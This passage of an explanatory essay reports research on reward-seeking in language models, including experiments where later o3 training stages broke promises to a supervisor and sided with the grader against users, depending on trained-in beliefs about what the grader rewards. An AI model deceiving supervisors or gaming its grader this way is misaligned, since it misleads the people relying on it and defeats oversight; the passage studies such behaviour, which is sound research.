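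The researchers separated them by changing what the model believed. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. A second copy learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Stage of training | Promises broken, if the grader rewards finishing the task | Promises broken, if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
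|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model broke promises about as often before reading the documents about finishing the task as it did afterwards, so the documents did not teach it to do this. Believing that the grader wanted honesty did change its behaviour. At this stage, its honesty depended largely on whether it expected honesty to earn a reward.

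This test used a single scenario, but a broader test found a similar result. Across 14 coding evaluations, the researchers gave the model false beliefs about harmless matters of style, such as whether to use double quotation marks. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers, although the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, so later versions had not simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

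Højmark and colleagues also compared gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on tests of its code. Beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating version's by 86.

One explanation for the trend is that reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader will reward and doing it, works in every task. Suppose a model trains for 10,000 episodes spread over 100 tasks. A trick that works in only one task can earn rewards in about 100 episodes, while reward-seeking can earn them in all 10,000. The blog post *Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which reward-seeking could win even if it was very rare at first, provided that the training was varied enough. The robots had only one task, so a general strategy would have had no such advantage even if their networks had been able to represent one.

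In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues turn such reasoning into a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. They tested it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. Researchers could eventually use it to identify what causes a trait in trained models, as the experiments with disabled lamps did for robots.

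None of this makes reward-seeking inevitable. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes it as one of several motivations that would score well in training, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Developers can try to make the intended motivation score equally well. For example, they can tell the model during training that exploiting a flaw in the grader is acceptable there, so that it can earn the reward without disobeying its instructions.

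Training can also spread good traits. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer* describes a model that OpenAI trained partly on conversations testing truthfulness, fairness and similar qualities. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including measures of deception and honesty, though many of these benchmarks probably overlap. Training on health conversations alone also improved results outside health. These results are closer to what Boudry and Friederich would expect from domestication, and they depended on a grader that could recognise the traits OpenAI wanted.

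### Why the evidence has to come from the models

The o3 results also show that one system may be a poor guide to another, since the early and late versions reacted very differently to beliefs about the grader. If results don't carry over reliably between two stages of the same model, we can't use a robot with 30 weights to estimate how often a language model deceives. Even the late version may differ from the o3 that OpenAI released, which had safety training as well.

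Studying the models directly also requires sound methods. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals of its own, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes, and had no strong theory of what they were looking for. Summerfield and colleagues see the same risks in AI research. The reporters who described robots as liars and heroes also attributed too many human traits to their subjects, which were far simpler machines.

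Transcripts of a model's reasoning are especially tempting to use as anecdotes. Højmark and colleagues print several that contain reasoning about how to satisfy a grader, and openly label them as cherry-picked. Counting such transcripts would not have revealed the change in o3 either, because in separate tests two versions of the model had about the same share of transcripts with explicit reasoning about the grader, 30 to 32 per cent.

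Unlike the robots, a model asked to choose between its grader and its users may side with the users because it expects graders to reward that answer, as happened in one transcript. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's preferences in the prompt, where the model might have recognised a test.

Their experiment measured how often the model broke its promise, but not what the supervisor believed or lost as a result, so it doesn't show whether anyone was harmed. A full test for functional deception would also have to measure the effects on people who rely on what the model says.
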